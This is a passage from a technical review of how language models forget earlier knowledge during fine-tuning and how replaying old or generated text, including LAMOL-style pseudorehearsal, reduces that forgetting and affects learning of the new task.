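With a replay share of 1%, the old facts' average must be 99 times as large as the new facts' average to cancel it. That is unlikely at the start, so a small share should not prevent the initial collapse. But once the model has learned which answers the new facts have in common, their average becomes small, and even 1% replay could speed up the recovery. By this reasoning, replay matters most when the new facts follow a pattern, because the shift then does not reverse by itself.

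Bethune and colleagues' results are evidence against another possible explanation, that 1% replay is enough because the old and new text overlap. If that were the reason, replay would help least with unfamiliar text. But a 1% share divides the first term of the formula by about 28 for mathematics problems and by only 2 for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text. Overlap does seem to reduce forgetting when there is no replay, since fine-tuning on Wikipedia did little damage.

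The third explanation is spare capacity, which Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested most directly in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained two copies of a 6-million-parameter model, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and fine-tuned both on Spanish. With replay, the first copy improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The second could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English, however strongly they weighted the replay. Models of this size also failed to reach a low loss in both languages when trained on a mixture from the start, so the order of training did not cause the trade-off.

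Capacity is therefore necessary, but it does not explain why a small share of replayed text works. Models with ample capacity still forgot without replay, and replay reduced forgetting much more than model size did. Bethune and colleagues suggest that their formula describes how a model divides its parameters between old and new text. This is still a hypothesis because another formula without this interpretation fits almost as well, with an error of 0.67%.

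Training length also matters. In Bethune and colleagues' formula, using 100 times as much fine-tuning text multiplies the first term by 4 for scientific papers and by nearly 8 for mathematics problems. Their runs were short and used a low learning rate, which may be why 1% replay was enough in those runs, while 10% left clear forgetting in the 12-billion-parameter model. None of the experiments here varies capacity, overlap and training length together.

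*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory that makes small replay shares look less effective. It analyzes a one-layer transformer in which each token of a question supports certain answers. Suppose that "John" occurs with one set of answers in the old data and another in the new. At the end of training, the fraction of support from "John" that goes to the old answers equals the replay share. Without replay, the old answers lose all support from that token, and penalties on weight changes only delay the loss. But the theory describes the end point of training, and the 96% recovery suggests that real networks may be far from it.

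Ding and colleagues' two-layer theory does not predict how much replay these models need. It assumes full replay with equal weight for every task. Changing the weights to give a 1% replay share still yields no prediction, because without negative overlaps an old feature never shrinks, so the growth equation has no minimum share. The theory also cannot represent a model that has run out of capacity. Because its output layer is fixed and it has no normalization, it cannot describe knowledge that a common shift hides and later reveals. It does not predict the exponents in the scaling law either.

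### Replaying text that the model wrote

Companies rarely publish their pretraining data, so anyone else who fine-tunes their models needs other text to replay. One option is pseudorehearsal, in which the original model generates this text.

It can make a model forget many facts. The table shows Zheng and colleagues' results on the old questions after training on the new task. Accuracy on the new task was above 99% in every row.

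| Method | Accuracy on old questions (%) |
|---|---|
| No replay | 11.2 |
| Generated replay (LAMOL) | 18.9 |
| No replay, lowest seven layers frozen | 44.2 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6 |

LAMOL uses a special prompt to make the model generate examples that resemble its old training data. Zheng and colleagues removed generated texts that were badly formatted, duplicated or did not match the real old data, which left fewer than 20% of them. Even replaying stored data left accuracy below the 96% that retraining recovered, so replay did not restore access to all the knowledge the model retained.

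Better prompts help. Wang and colleagues take short passages from the new data that receive high attention scores and have the old model continue them. The generated text is then more likely to contain old facts that share names or phrases with the new ones. They tested this on other invented biographies with a 160-million-parameter model. Here is the percentage of old facts for which the model got the first token right:

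| Replay share | LAMOL | Prompts from the new data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.0 | 55.9 |
| 33% | 20.9 | 54.9 |
| 20% | 20.5 | 49.8 |
| 10% | 12.9 | 22.0 |

The model got about 94% of the new facts right in every case. Reducing the share from 50% to 20% reduced the benefit by only a few points, but at 10% most of the benefit was gone. With stored text, replaying one biography of every person prevented more forgetting than replaying two biographies of half the people.

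Marek and colleagues, by contrast, found that generated text worked as well as real text. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Their best method penalized changes in the probabilities the model assigned to every possible next token, compared with a frozen copy of the original, rather than training the model to predict the replayed tokens.

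The type of penalty mattered more in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned to write code for hardware design. They generated replay text by giving the model only the marker that opens a document, and also tried another model's public pretraining data as a substitute. The penalty on changed probabilities almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Ordinary training on the substitute data caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model also had to learn unfamiliar text.

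The results probably conflict because the studies measured different things. Marek and colleagues tested average loss and general benchmarks, for which a sample of typical text may be enough. The biography tests cover individual people, and a model is unlikely to write about each of them by chance.

Benchmarks can also hide this difference. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of mostly legal text, then tested it on MMLU, a four-choice test on which guessing would score 25%. Without replay, the model scored 22.5% on the non-legal part and 24.4% on the legal part. Replay with their prompts raised these scores to 40.2% and 30.9%. Because the model without replay did no better than chance even on the subject it had just been trained on, it may have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all. The higher scores therefore do not show how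 many facts replay preserved.

### Effects on the new task

Replay can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. They shortened pretraining to make room for the replayed text, so the total number of steps stayed the same. With the best replay share, the models learned as much as they would have without replay from 1.87 times as many tokens of instructions, 1.49 times as many of mathematics or 1.09 times as many of code.

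The benefit nearly disappeared when pretraining had already included much of the new material. Replay no longer helped with code when 75% of the code data was moved to the first stage.

Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models. For replay, they used public text similar to the original training data. Accuracy on a web navigation task was 32.9% without replay and improved by up to 4.5% with it. Accuracy on questions in Basque, a language rare in web text, improved by up to 2%. These runs kept all the new data and added the replayed text, so they needed more computation.

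Bethune and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind. Replay shares of up to 5% barely changed the loss on the new text, but sometimes lowered it slightly when there was little new text.

Kotha and Liang suggest two causes. Fine-tuning is unstable for the first few steps, and replay slightly reduces this instability. A model also tends to overfit a small dataset, and they give a simple example in which a few noisy data points cause the failure. The second cause resembles the signal-noise model, where replayed examples strengthen a new feature in proportion to their overlap with it. The order of the three gains fits this, since the instructions were closest to the web text and the code was furthest from it. However, the loss itself fell by about the same amount for all three, so the evidence for an effect of overlap is weak.
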